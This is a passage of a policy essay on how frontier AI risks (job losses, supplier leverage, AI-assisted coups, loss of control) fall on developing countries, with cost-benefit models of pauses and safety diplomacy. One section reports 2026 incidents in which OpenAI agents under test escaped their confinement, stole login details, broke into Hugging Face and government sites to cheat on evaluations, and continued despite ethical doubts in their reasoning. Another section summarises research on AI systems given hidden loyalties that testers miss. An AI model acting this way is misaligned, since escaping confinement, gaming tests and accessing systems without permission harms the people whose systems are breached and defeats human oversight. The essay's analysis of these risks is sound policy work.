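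Most frontier safety measures would do little to prevent either kind of loss. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, or reporting incidents in which it deceives users, does not stop a company from using it to answer customers' calls. Successful safety measures might even speed up job losses, since a bank is more likely to replace staff with an AI system it trusts not to invent refunds or leak account details.

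Limits on the pace of AI development would give governments more time to build payment systems and train people for other work. This could matter a lot because these systems take a long time to build. The extra time would help most in countries that have already started building them, because a two-year delay does little for a government that doesn't use it to prepare.

Slowing the development of new models would not stop companies from using existing ones. The World Bank's projections to 2035 suggest that AI's effect on developing countries will depend more on how fast people adopt it than on how fast it improves. In the fastest scenarios, adoption in these countries rises almost twentyfold, while exposure rises only about fourfold. Outsourcing, however, depends on whether foreign clients adopt AI, and they may be waiting for better models. Slower development would therefore probably protect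 call centres more than these projections suggest, but it would also delay tools that could help farmers and nurses.

People who doubt that slowing AI is the answer can argue that changes to taxation, trade and access would address job losses more directly. American companies, for example, have paid less than 5% tax on automation equipment and software, but about 25% on average in payroll and income taxes when they hired people for the same tasks. Taxing the two more equally would weaken the incentive to replace workers, including some overseas, without affecting what AI developers build.

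Poorer countries do not control many of these decisions. The Philippines cannot change American tax law, and it has limited power to tax the profits of an American company that replaces a Manila call centre with software. It can tax digital services sold to its own people, but call centres serve customers abroad. Trade agreements might keep foreign markets open to Philippine services, but they cannot force foreign companies to keep buying them.

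Governments have more control over access to AI, although widening it costs money. Cheaper internet and basic training would help more people use AI to earn a living, whatever happens to call centres. The World Bank suggests that governments pay for support and retraining partly by cutting subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which cost about 8% of GDP worldwide. Cutting them would be politically difficult, because many of the people who would pay more for fuel are poor.

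## Who loses most from concentrated power or loss of control?

Advanced AI could give some governments power over others, give some rulers more power over their own people, or escape human control. Poorer countries are probably the most vulnerable to pressure from a foreign AI supplier. It is less clear that they would lose most from an AI-assisted seizure of power, because the worst seizure would probably happen in a country that builds the systems. If AI escaped control and killed everyone, all countries would be equally badly off.

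### What a supplier can do

Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026). The 23-fold gap overstates the American lead because it leaves out government money, which matters more in China. Developers in these two countries also produce most of the leading models.

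Computing power is harder to compare. Cai and Guan report 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and about 260 in the whole of Africa. But a small server room counts the same as a vast AI campus in these figures, which is why Germany ranks ahead of China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's total.

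Most customers use the leading models over the internet, on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore close an account, raise the price or change the rules at short notice, and its government may order it to. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software developers in China from its models.

Customers can also lose access because of a dispute between other governments. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. The case did not involve AI, but a ministry that ran its benefits system on a hosted AI model could lose access to the model in the same way.

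A supplier can also gain from a customer's dependence without cutting off service. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for a hosted model, and moving to a rival would cost $30 million in new software and training. Over a five-year contract, the supplier could charge up to $6 million a year more before the ministry would save money by leaving. It could also ask for things other than money, such as access to health records.

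Open models offer some protection, because a government that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer decides. But the government still needs chips to run the model, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips. Cai and Guan also recommend contract terms that keep customers from getting locked in to one provider.

Rich countries depend on these suppliers too, but many have something to bargain with. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Among developing countries, Cai and Guan think India and Brazil can shape some of the rules, while Pacific and Caribbean states mostly have to work through regional and international bodies. The poorest countries have the least bargaining power, but they also run few services on AI, so a cut-off would do them little damage today and more as they adopt it.

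Some safety measures add to suppliers' power. Anthropic had good reason to keep its Mythos model from the public, but by choosing which organisations could use it, the company also chose which could fix their software first.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to earn the money that pays for both. When enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. In the Philippines in 1986, marines refused to attack crowds protecting army rebels, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days.

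In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make this cooperation less necessary. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could train a system to have a hidden loyalty that testers miss. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

AI can already do some of the work of a secret police force. East Germany's employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At that rate, a country of 20 million would need about 110,000. Now suppose each of those 20 million people produces 5,000 words a day in calls and messages, and a cheap model can read 750,000 words for ten cents:

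20 million × 5,000 ÷ 750,000 × $0.10 ≈ $13,000 a day

That is about $5 million a year, which even a low-income government could afford. Intercepting the messages would cost extra, and people would still have to make the arrests. Replacing soldiers is much harder, because it would take large numbers of armed robots and drones as well as software.

AI might also make rulers less dependent on their citizens' taxes. Governments with plenty of oil money can often ignore their citizens' demands because they do not rely on those taxes. AI could have a similar effect if machines produced most of a country's income and a few companies paid most of its tax. But a country that imports its AI would collect little of that tax, so this danger is greatest in the countries where the AI companies are based.

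Weak courts and legislatures probably make a takeover more likely. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Myanmar, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, all developing countries. But these coups show that plotters in such countries can succeed without AI. In Niger, the president's own guard detained him. Coups like these would fail Ireri and colleagues' test of whether AI made the difference.

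AI might therefore increase the risk of a takeover more in countries where one now seems almost impossible. Strong courts can stop a coup mainly because thousands of soldiers and officials would obey a judge rather than the plotters. If AI systems loyal to one faction did those people's jobs, a court order might have little effect.

The countries that build the systems also have more people who could misuse them. A plotter would normally need access to a model's training to give it a hidden loyalty. A president who buys a surveillance system from abroad may rely less on police officers but will rely more on the supplier, who could switch it off or secretly keep control of it. Few low-income governments have the experts to check for secret control.

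A faction that seized power in Washington or Beijing could also control AI systems that much of the world uses. People in Ghana would have no vote there and no realistic way to resist. Weak institutions make AI-assisted repression by domestic governments more likely in poorer countries, but a takeover in the United States or China could do more harm, including to people in those poorer countries.

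### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were OpenAI's, and nobody had told them to do it. OpenAI (2026) describes what happened:

1. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters it uses in its products.
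2. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through another program. They found an unknown flaw in that program and exploited it.
3. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with an internet connection.
4. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.
5. They used stolen login details and other unknown flaws to get into its servers and take the answers.

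Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed unusual activity, and the company later deactivated the prototype.

Experts disagree about whether to call this going rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the agent simply cheated at its task. That seems right about its motive, since all the evidence suggests the models were only trying to get a good score. But it is not very reassuring, because OpenAI had tried to confine the models and they treated the barriers as one more problem to solve.

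A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was doing a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent got into both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

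By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in the agent's written reasoning, but the agent carried on. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suspects that earlier training had similarly rewarded successful cheating. OpenAI has since blocked its models from using the live internet during training and tests.

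None of these cases was a catastrophe. People stopped the worst of them, and the damage seems to have been limited. But they are good evidence that a leading developer could not reliably keep its agents within limits or find out promptly when they crossed them. In October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

### Where the victims were

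Most of the known victims were in rich countries. Agents tried to get into the websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* (Bacon, 2026). Outside researchers found attacks on other Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). Agents also took over a German wiki.

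But at least one developing country had victims. In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a "critical" alert about AI agents that had reached live computer systems at Indian organisations. Each organisation found out only when the AI provider disclosed the incident, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). The agents were being tested when they read personal and confidential records, Kanchwala reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*. They got in through exposed login details, publicly available code and cloud accounts with too many permissions. The news reports do not name the companies that made the agents.

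The list of known victims is also incomplete. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Few of those organisations have been publicly identified.

Rich countries may have more victims because they put more data online, much of it in English, and agents go where the data is. That would make rich countries more exposed, as with ordinary cyberattacks. Vulnerability is harder to judge from these cases. An organisation's own skills may matter more than its country's income in noticing intruders. No Indian organisation noticed its intruder, but Australia, a far richer country, apparently learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, while Hugging Face, a technology company, caught its intruder.

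Countries also differ in their legal right to be told about serious AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report these to its AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. Fortune (2026) writes that OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the German wiki, and that no American law required one. A small developing country could pass a similar law, but it would struggle to enforce it against a company with no office or large market there.

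### If everyone dies, no country is hit hardest

If loss of control over AI killed everyone, the death rate would be the same in rich and developing countries, however good or bad their hospitals.

The vulnerability argument weakens well before that point. The death rate in poorer countries cannot exceed 100%, so if a catastrophe kills a share *r* of people in rich countries, the rate in poorer ones can be at most 1/*r* times as high. If 10% of people in rich countries die, the rate in poorer countries could be up to ten times as high. If 50% die, it could be at most twice as high, and if 90% die, only about 1.1 times.

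Even if everyone died, poorer countries would lose more by one measure, years of life per person. The median age is about 15 in Niger and 49 in Japan, so a typical person in Niger would lose roughly 50 years of life and a typical person in Japan fewer than 40. This difference comes from Niger's younger population and does not mean that people there are less able to withstand the catastrophe.

The argument can therefore apply only to partial catastrophes, such as one in which AI agents brought down payment systems and power grids without killing most people. People in Malawi and California have equal reason to want a lower risk of extinction.

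### Risks that other people chose

People in developing countries may have a different complaint about the extreme case, which is that others chose the risk for them. The argument from consent goes like this:

1. AI developers, with their governments' permission, are taking some risk of killing everyone.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk unless they agree to it, or at least have a share in the decision or the gains.
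3. Most people in developing countries have no share in the decision and may get little of the gain.

Therefore, developers are wronging these people, even if the catastrophe never happens.

Abungu and colleagues call mass death in the Global South especially unjust for similar reasons. The argument from consent goes further, because the wrong is imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it. It does not require poorer countries to suffer more than rich ones, so it still works if everyone would die.

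The obvious reply is that many technologies impose risks across borders. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, radioactive rain fell on Wales, and Britain kept restrictions on some Welsh sheep farms until 2012. Welsh farmers had no say over the Soviet reactor. If everyone at risk had a veto, no country could run a nuclear power station, an airline or a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses.

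This is a good reason not to require everyone's consent, but it doesn't defeat a weaker version of the second premise. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Air travel arguably meets this standard, because most people get something from it, even if only cheaper goods or faster medical supplies. AI might meet it too. If it brought poorer countries a century of progress in a decade, as the World Bank hopes, many people there might gladly accept a small risk.

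Unlike most cross-border harms, extinction could not be compensated afterwards, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. By contrast, the Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over the country's north in 1978. People at risk of extinction can only be protected in advance, by reducing the risk or giving them a say in whether to take it.

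The argument also applies to many people outside developing countries. Germans cannot vote in American elections either, and Chinese citizens have little say over what DeepSeek builds, whereas American voters can at least elect politicians who promise to regulate AI. The argument therefore applies to anyone without political influence over the developers, in rich and poor countries alike.

A country can have a say in the decision without having a veto. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. A similar rule for AI would have entitled Australia to hear about the Medicare breach soon after OpenAI discovered it.

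To agree to a risk in advance, a government has to understand what it is accepting. Cai and Guan point out that it is easy to get developing countries to sign declarations and much harder to enable them to evaluate models themselves. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has spoken of a "kill switch" for AI, but a government that cannot test a model would need someone else to tell it when to ask for one.

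## Does greater vulnerability make frontier safety a priority for poorer states?

Greater vulnerability gives a poorer state a reason to support frontier safety, but other considerations can outweigh it. A government also has to ask what its people would lose from a safety measure, whether its support would change anything, and what else it could do with the same staff and money. Testing and incident reporting are cheap enough for almost any country to support. A long pause in AI development makes sense only for a government that thinks the danger is large or expects little from AI.

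### How much growth could AI bring?

The main drawback of slowing AI down is losing the growth and medicine it would have brought. The World Bank says AI could bring medical, legal, educational and farming services to billions of people in a decade when this might otherwise take a century. This depends on governments moving quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) describes the forecast more broadly as "a century's worth of development within a decade", but the World Bank's claim is not a forecast of GDP.

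Many countries are far from meeting those conditions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. By mid-2026 Rwanda was the only one of 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy. According to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026), the Bank's economists think debt and weak investment have left the poorest countries with little capacity to build what they need.

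The IMF's *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's GDP about 4% larger after ten years if it spreads quickly through many sectors and if power, internet access and skills improve. Under current conditions, the estimated gain is only 0.4%.

The tenfold gap comes from the way they calculate it. For each sector they multiply three numbers:

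share of tasks AI affects × share of firms or workers using it × savings on each task

All three factors are low in the region. About four fifths of jobs have little exposure to AI, and fewer than 10% of people use it. But the gain is the product of the three factors, so doubling each would make the gain eight times as large.

### When is a year's delay worth it?

Suppose a government has to decide whether to support a one-year pause in AI development. Call the benefit its country would lose *B* and the cost of a catastrophe *L*, both measured in years of GDP. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* and the pause would cut it by *r*, the expected losses are:

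Without the pause: *p* × *L*

With the pause: (*p* − *r*) × *L* + *B*

The pause is worthwhile if *r* is greater than *B* ÷ *L*.

The IMF's forecast gives a rough value for *B*. If AI would have made GDP 4% larger over ten years but the gains arrive a year late, the country loses about 0.4% of GDP in each of those years, or 0.04 years of GDP in total. *L* would be 0.4 for a vulnerable country that lost a tenth of its income for four years, and 0.1 for a more resilient one that recovered after a year.

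| What AI would do for the country | Benefit lost (*B*) | Cut in risk needed, vulnerable country | Cut in risk needed, resilient country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP by 0.4% | 0.004 | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |
| Raise GDP by 4% | 0.04 | 10 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| Raise GDP by 50% | 0.5 | No cut is enough | No cut is enough |

Vulnerability lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a pause, as proponents of the vulnerability argument would expect, but large expected gains from AI raise it. If AI would make the vulnerable country 50% richer, the pause would have to cut the risk by 125 percentage points, which is impossible.

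If a pause must cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, a government that puts that risk at 5% should reject it, even if it would work perfectly. But the countries least ready to use AI, with few users and unreliable electricity, lose the least by waiting because they would have gained little from AI in the meantime. Their governments may still reasonably hope to become readier.

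The example so far counts only income. Suppose the government values a life at 100 times the average yearly income, and the catastrophe would also kill 1% of its people. *L* then rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Delay can also lead to deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If AI would have led to a vaccine that halved these deaths, a year's delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. That is roughly 0.02% of the region's people, which raises *B* from 0.04 to about 0.06. Both changes together lower the threshold to about 4 percentage points.

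The delay to medicine might be less than a full year, though. The World Bank points out that a company using AI to discover drugs faster may still be held up by its capacity to run human trials.

Growth also makes countries more resilient. If GDP is 4% larger, a government that collects 15% of it in tax has another 0.6% of GDP to spend each year. That is more than a third of what low-income countries now spend on all social protection. The extra revenue would reduce the damage from later catastrophes of any kind, though growth based on AI would probably also expose more payments and public records to hackers.

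### Extinction, and people who cannot wait

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, *L* is the value of all future income. If a government treats that as worth 25 years of current GDP, a pause that costs 0.04 years of GDP needs to cut the risk by only 0.16 percentage points to break even. But every country would lose everything, so a poorer country's vulnerability no longer gives it a special reason to support the pause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar comparison for humanity as a whole, between the growth advanced AI might bring and the risk of extinction.

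In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that even a large risk from building AI far more capable than people is often worth taking. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will eventually die and such an AI might give them much longer and healthier lives. In the paper's analysis, the best date for building it moves earlier when the worst-off get extra weight.

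The people least able to survive a catastrophe may also be harmed most by waiting for a cure, which is a serious problem for the vulnerability argument. But this objection assumes that the benefits of AI would reach them. During COVID-19, most people in Sierra Leone caught the virus before they could get a vaccine. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the paper's calculation left out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that it was only one part of a fuller view and not a position he would endorse overall.

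The timing of a pause also affects how much it reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid progress in which researchers gradually learn to make AI safer. In this model, a month's pause at the start cuts the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.117, which would raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 56%. A pause that moves computing power into safety research cuts the hazard by more than twice as much.

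The benefit shrinks as the months pass, and after about 16 months a pause makes things worse. By then people are living with a dangerous model, and pausing prolongs their exposure to it. Bostrom often prefers to move quickly and pause briefly near the end. The two views are compatible if more capable models make safety research much more productive, but nobody knows whether they will. The exact numbers depend on the modelling assumptions, so they are a poor basis for deciding how long a real pause should last.

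### Would a slower frontier delay the benefits?

Pausing frontier AI development would not stop people from using existing AI. Many of the World Bank's best examples are small, cheap tools. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori, which works by text message on basic phones, gave pupils nearly a year's worth of extra learning for as little as $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI helped clinics screen 40% more patients a day for eye damage caused by diabetes. AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560.

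If only a quarter of the IMF's 4% gain depends on new frontier models, *B* falls to 0.01. Counting income alone, the vulnerable country then needs risk to fall by 2.5 percentage points instead of 10. A commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* went much further, predicting that economic growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, as people adapted it to robotics and other uses. That is a guess, but companies and governments have probably barely begun to use the AI they already have.

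The two kinds of AI are partly connected. Developers often build local tools on open models from large companies, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, so slowing frontier development would eventually slow improvement in those tools too. It might also delay the fall in prices that makes capable AI affordable for a rural clinic.

Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the report's foreword that developing countries should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. But he also writes that they do not need frontier models to benefit from AI. If so, they would lose less from slower frontier development than the Bank's optimism about AI might suggest.

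### Testing and reporting cost less than waiting

Many safety measures involve little or no delay. If governments required two months of testing before each major release, and this delayed everything by two months in total, the lost benefit would be a sixth of that from a year's pause. The vulnerable country would then need the testing to cut risk by about 1.7 percentage points for the delay to be worthwhile. Requiring developers to report serious incidents within days would delay almost nothing.

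Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, where OECD head Mathias Cormann called for developers to slow down occasionally to test, audit and share information. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. By the time of the panel, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports. These reports describe how developers manage risk, but a company can take part without telling every affected government about every accident.

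Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, used the example of the A380, a large airliner, to explain why good tests take time. When it came into service, researchers had to measure the turbulence behind it under different conditions before regulators could decide how far back other planes should stay. AI regulators will need similar evidence before they can set useful limits. In the meantime, developers would pay for most of the testing, and a government such as Malawi's could benefit without contributing anything.

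### Can small states influence AI developers?

No small state can order OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop training a model. Even a very vulnerable country has little practical reason to put much effort into frontier safety if its support makes no difference. Developing countries have several kinds of influence, some much stronger than others.

Developing countries have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, but they have much less presence elsewhere. A UN count cited by the World Bank covered seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN system. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none. Even where developing countries have a majority, their votes do not bind countries that reject the result. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country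 has joined it.

According to the World Bank, most users of four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, were in developing countries in 2025. AI companies offered hundreds of millions of Indians free access to premium tools, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, so they clearly value that market. But free users bring in little money for now, and a company can leave a smaller market. Meta said it might withdraw from Nigeria when a tribunal there upheld a $220 million fine against it in 2025.

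Poorer states can still influence an AI company by threatening to block its product. In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, an AI assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government lifted the ban five days later, once xAI had added safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok, and regulators in richer countries were pressing xAI, so it is hard to say how much the Philippine ban achieved alone.

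Developing countries mine several materials that the AI industry needs. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, and prices rose sharply after it suspended exports in 2025. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, and chips need little of it. An export ban would also reduce Congo's income, and it would affect careful and careless AI developers alike. China has much more leverage from minerals because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers struggle to replace.

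A government can set conditions for companies that want to build data centres on its land. In 2024, a Chilean court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre because of a long drought, and Google agreed to redesign it to use air cooling instead of water. That worked because Google wanted to build there. India is in a much stronger position than sub-Saharan Africa, which has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and whose existing sites mainly serve telecoms companies and ordinary cloud customers.

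Small countries with cheap electricity might matter more as places where companies can avoid AI regulation. Abungu and colleagues begin their 2023 paper with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that a single weak link could undermine global rules on AI. A company that disliked the rules in California might train its next model in a country with looser ones. The country could refuse, but it would lose the investment, possibly to a neighbour.

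Countries can avoid competing in this way by forming a coalition and agreeing on common rules. ASEAN's ten or so members set up an AI safety network in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who campaigns for slower AI development, told the New Delhi panel that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries. This is true in total, but these governments have such different interests that they would find it hard to use that power together. Tallinn also said that company leaders want a slowdown but cannot manage it alone, which, if true, would give a coalition allies inside the industry.

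### Diplomats or backups?

Even a small chance of influence can justify some diplomacy. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a hypothetical country with a GDP of $10 billion some $4 billion. Employing two diplomats who specialise in AI, at $500,000 a year, would be worth the money if each year of their work reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 8,000.

Even if that reduction is achievable, the same $500,000 might do more good elsewhere. Suppose it pays for offline backups of the tax and payment systems, which would cut the damage from a catastrophe by $100 million. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the backups save an average of $5 million. To match that, the diplomats would have to cut the chance by one in 800, ten times the reduction needed to cover their cost. Two people from a small country are unlikely to manage this, and the backups would also help after a flood or an ordinary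 cyberattack.

But the diplomats would be reducing a risk to the whole world. If 40 similar countries share the cost of their work, each pays $12,500 and gets the same reduction in risk. The diplomats then need to cut the chance by only one in 320,000 for each country to break even. A joint team is also more likely to be heard.

Some people who study AI policy doubt that developing countries can build resilience fast enough for it to replace safeguards on AI models. Good defences depend on hospitals, competent ministries, public trust and supply chains, which take many years to develop. A country at war or with few electrical engineers might need months to recover from an attack on its power grid. If developers release a dangerous model because America and Britain can cope with it, the model may still harm people in countries with weaker defences.

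In one example, a region wants to set up its own digital bank. Criminals using AI attack every version until the founders give up, and people go back to cash. A foreign company then sells the region a well-protected system. The region now has a bank, but it depends on the company and has lost the chance to develop its own experts.

There are three partial answers to this pessimism:

- **Some defences are simple.** Airports around the world tightened their procedures after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few measures this simple would stop an engineered pandemic, though.
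- **Some are easy to copy.** Software repairs, for example, can reach users everywhere. This helps much more with cyberattacks than with disease.
- **Some are for sale.** At the New Delhi panel, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted developing countries to work with technology companies whose staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Buying protection is quicker than building it, but can make a country more dependent on its suppliers.

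Safeguards on frontier models may give poorer countries extra months to prepare for a new danger, but they are unlikely to give them the decades it takes to build a good health service. Open models trail closed ones by only months, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it to ignore its safeguards. Countries therefore need to use the extra months for measures they can finish quickly, such as backups, emergency communications and stocks of protective equipment.

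### Harms that are already happening

Many people think AI catastrophes are the wrong thing for developing countries to worry about. *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay by Singh and Vale from before ChatGPT's release, argued that rich countries had centered the debate on a future superintelligence while AI was already hurting people elsewhere. Singh and Vale pointed to autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa, lost outsourcing work, and pollution from mining and electronic waste. They considered these dangers as serious as the predicted ones and objected that fear of an apocalypse drew attention and research money away from existing harms.

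Like Abungu and colleagues, Singh and Vale start from the idea that poorer societies are more vulnerable, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. If weak institutions make every harm worse, a government should perhaps begin with the harms it is sure about. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly in developing countries and often from preventable causes. Given those deaths, a minister might find it strange to spend time on the behaviour of an AI model that does not exist yet.

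A rough calculation supports putting existing health problems ahead of frontier AI safety unless the risk is fairly high. In a country of 50 million people, a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 1% of the population means an average of 5,000 deaths a year. Malaria alone kills more than that in several African countries of about that size, and health workers know how to prevent many of those deaths. If the catastrophe would kill 10% of the population, the average rises to 50,000 deaths a year, and the case for ignoring the risk becomes much weaker.

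The two kinds of work also compete less than they seem to. They can require different people, since a diplomat at the UN cannot treat malaria, and the same rule can serve both. A requirement that companies report accidents, for example, would cover a leak of patients' records as well as an escaped AI agent. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether discussion of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but did not make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or other immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion in two rich countries, but weaker evidence about a small ministry, where staff who spend a week preparing for an AI summit have a week less for other work.

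Staff shortages are a problem. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. An authority that cannot investigate today's complaints cannot evaluate frontier models either, so for now it would have to rely on tests by others.

### Would safety rules protect the companies already ahead?

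Governments may also suspect that safety rules would make the current AI leaders' advantage permanent. If every developer had to pay $5 million for testing, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but 25% for a Nairobi start-up with $20 million. The large company can also afford lobbyists to help write the rules, and its government may find it convenient to describe foreign competitors as unsafe.

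One precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other states to forgo nuclear weapons. In return the five promised to pursue disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. India never signed, partly because it saw the treaty as discriminatory. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, Congo's foreign minister, objected to a similar division in AI, in which developing countries would be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

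Limits on open models would be the most damaging kind of lock-in. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION adapt open models to local languages and needs. The share of important new models that are open has been falling since 2020. If safety rules forbade open releases, a local developer would have to rent a model from a foreign company and accept its prices and conditions.

Rules can avoid much of this by applying only to the largest developers. California's 2025 law imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that train extremely large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would not apply to the start-up in Nairobi. But a small model trained on biological data can also be dangerous, as NTI warned, and a rule based only on size would miss it. Regulators could cover such models separately without restricting chatbots for farmers.

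Refusing all rules would not make the AI industry more equal. A few companies dominate frontier AI mainly because chips, data centres and researchers are expensive, and they gained that position with little regulation. The World Bank warns that without a common minimum standard, developing countries may remove protections to attract foreign investment. It also warns that digital trade agreements increasingly stop governments from demanding to see a company's source code or algorithms. A government that signs such an agreement without an exception for safety could lose the right to inspect an AI system that runs its hospitals.

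In return for their support, suspicious governments could also demand tests in their own languages, prompt warnings of accidents, access to computing power and exemptions for small local models. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that they should get firm dates for these benefits before agreeing to any limits.

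## What did developing countries seek in AI talks from 2023 to mid-2026?

In these talks, developing countries mostly asked for more computing power, training and money, and a greater say in the rules. A few also said that AI would harm them more than richer countries, but they rarely asked for safer frontier models. Of the main texts that governments had agreed by July 2026, only the earliest warns of catastrophe, and none says that a catastrophe would hit poorer countries hardest.

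### Ten developing countries at Bletchley

Britain hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. Ten of the 28 were low- or middle-income at the time: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Rwanda was the only low-income country.

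The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. It is particularly concerned with cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says many AI risks are international. The ten therefore accepted the first two premises of the vulnerability argument, that the hazard is real and that it crosses borders. But the declaration does not say that they are more exposed or less resilient. Where it discusses developing countries, it welcomes policies that would help them build AI capacity and close the development gap.

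Some of these countries spoke about safety at the summit, but for other reasons. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then an Indian minister, warned against letting innovation get ahead of regulation, as he thought governments had done with social media. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, said all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support AI for development, starting in Africa.

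### Two resolutions and a compact

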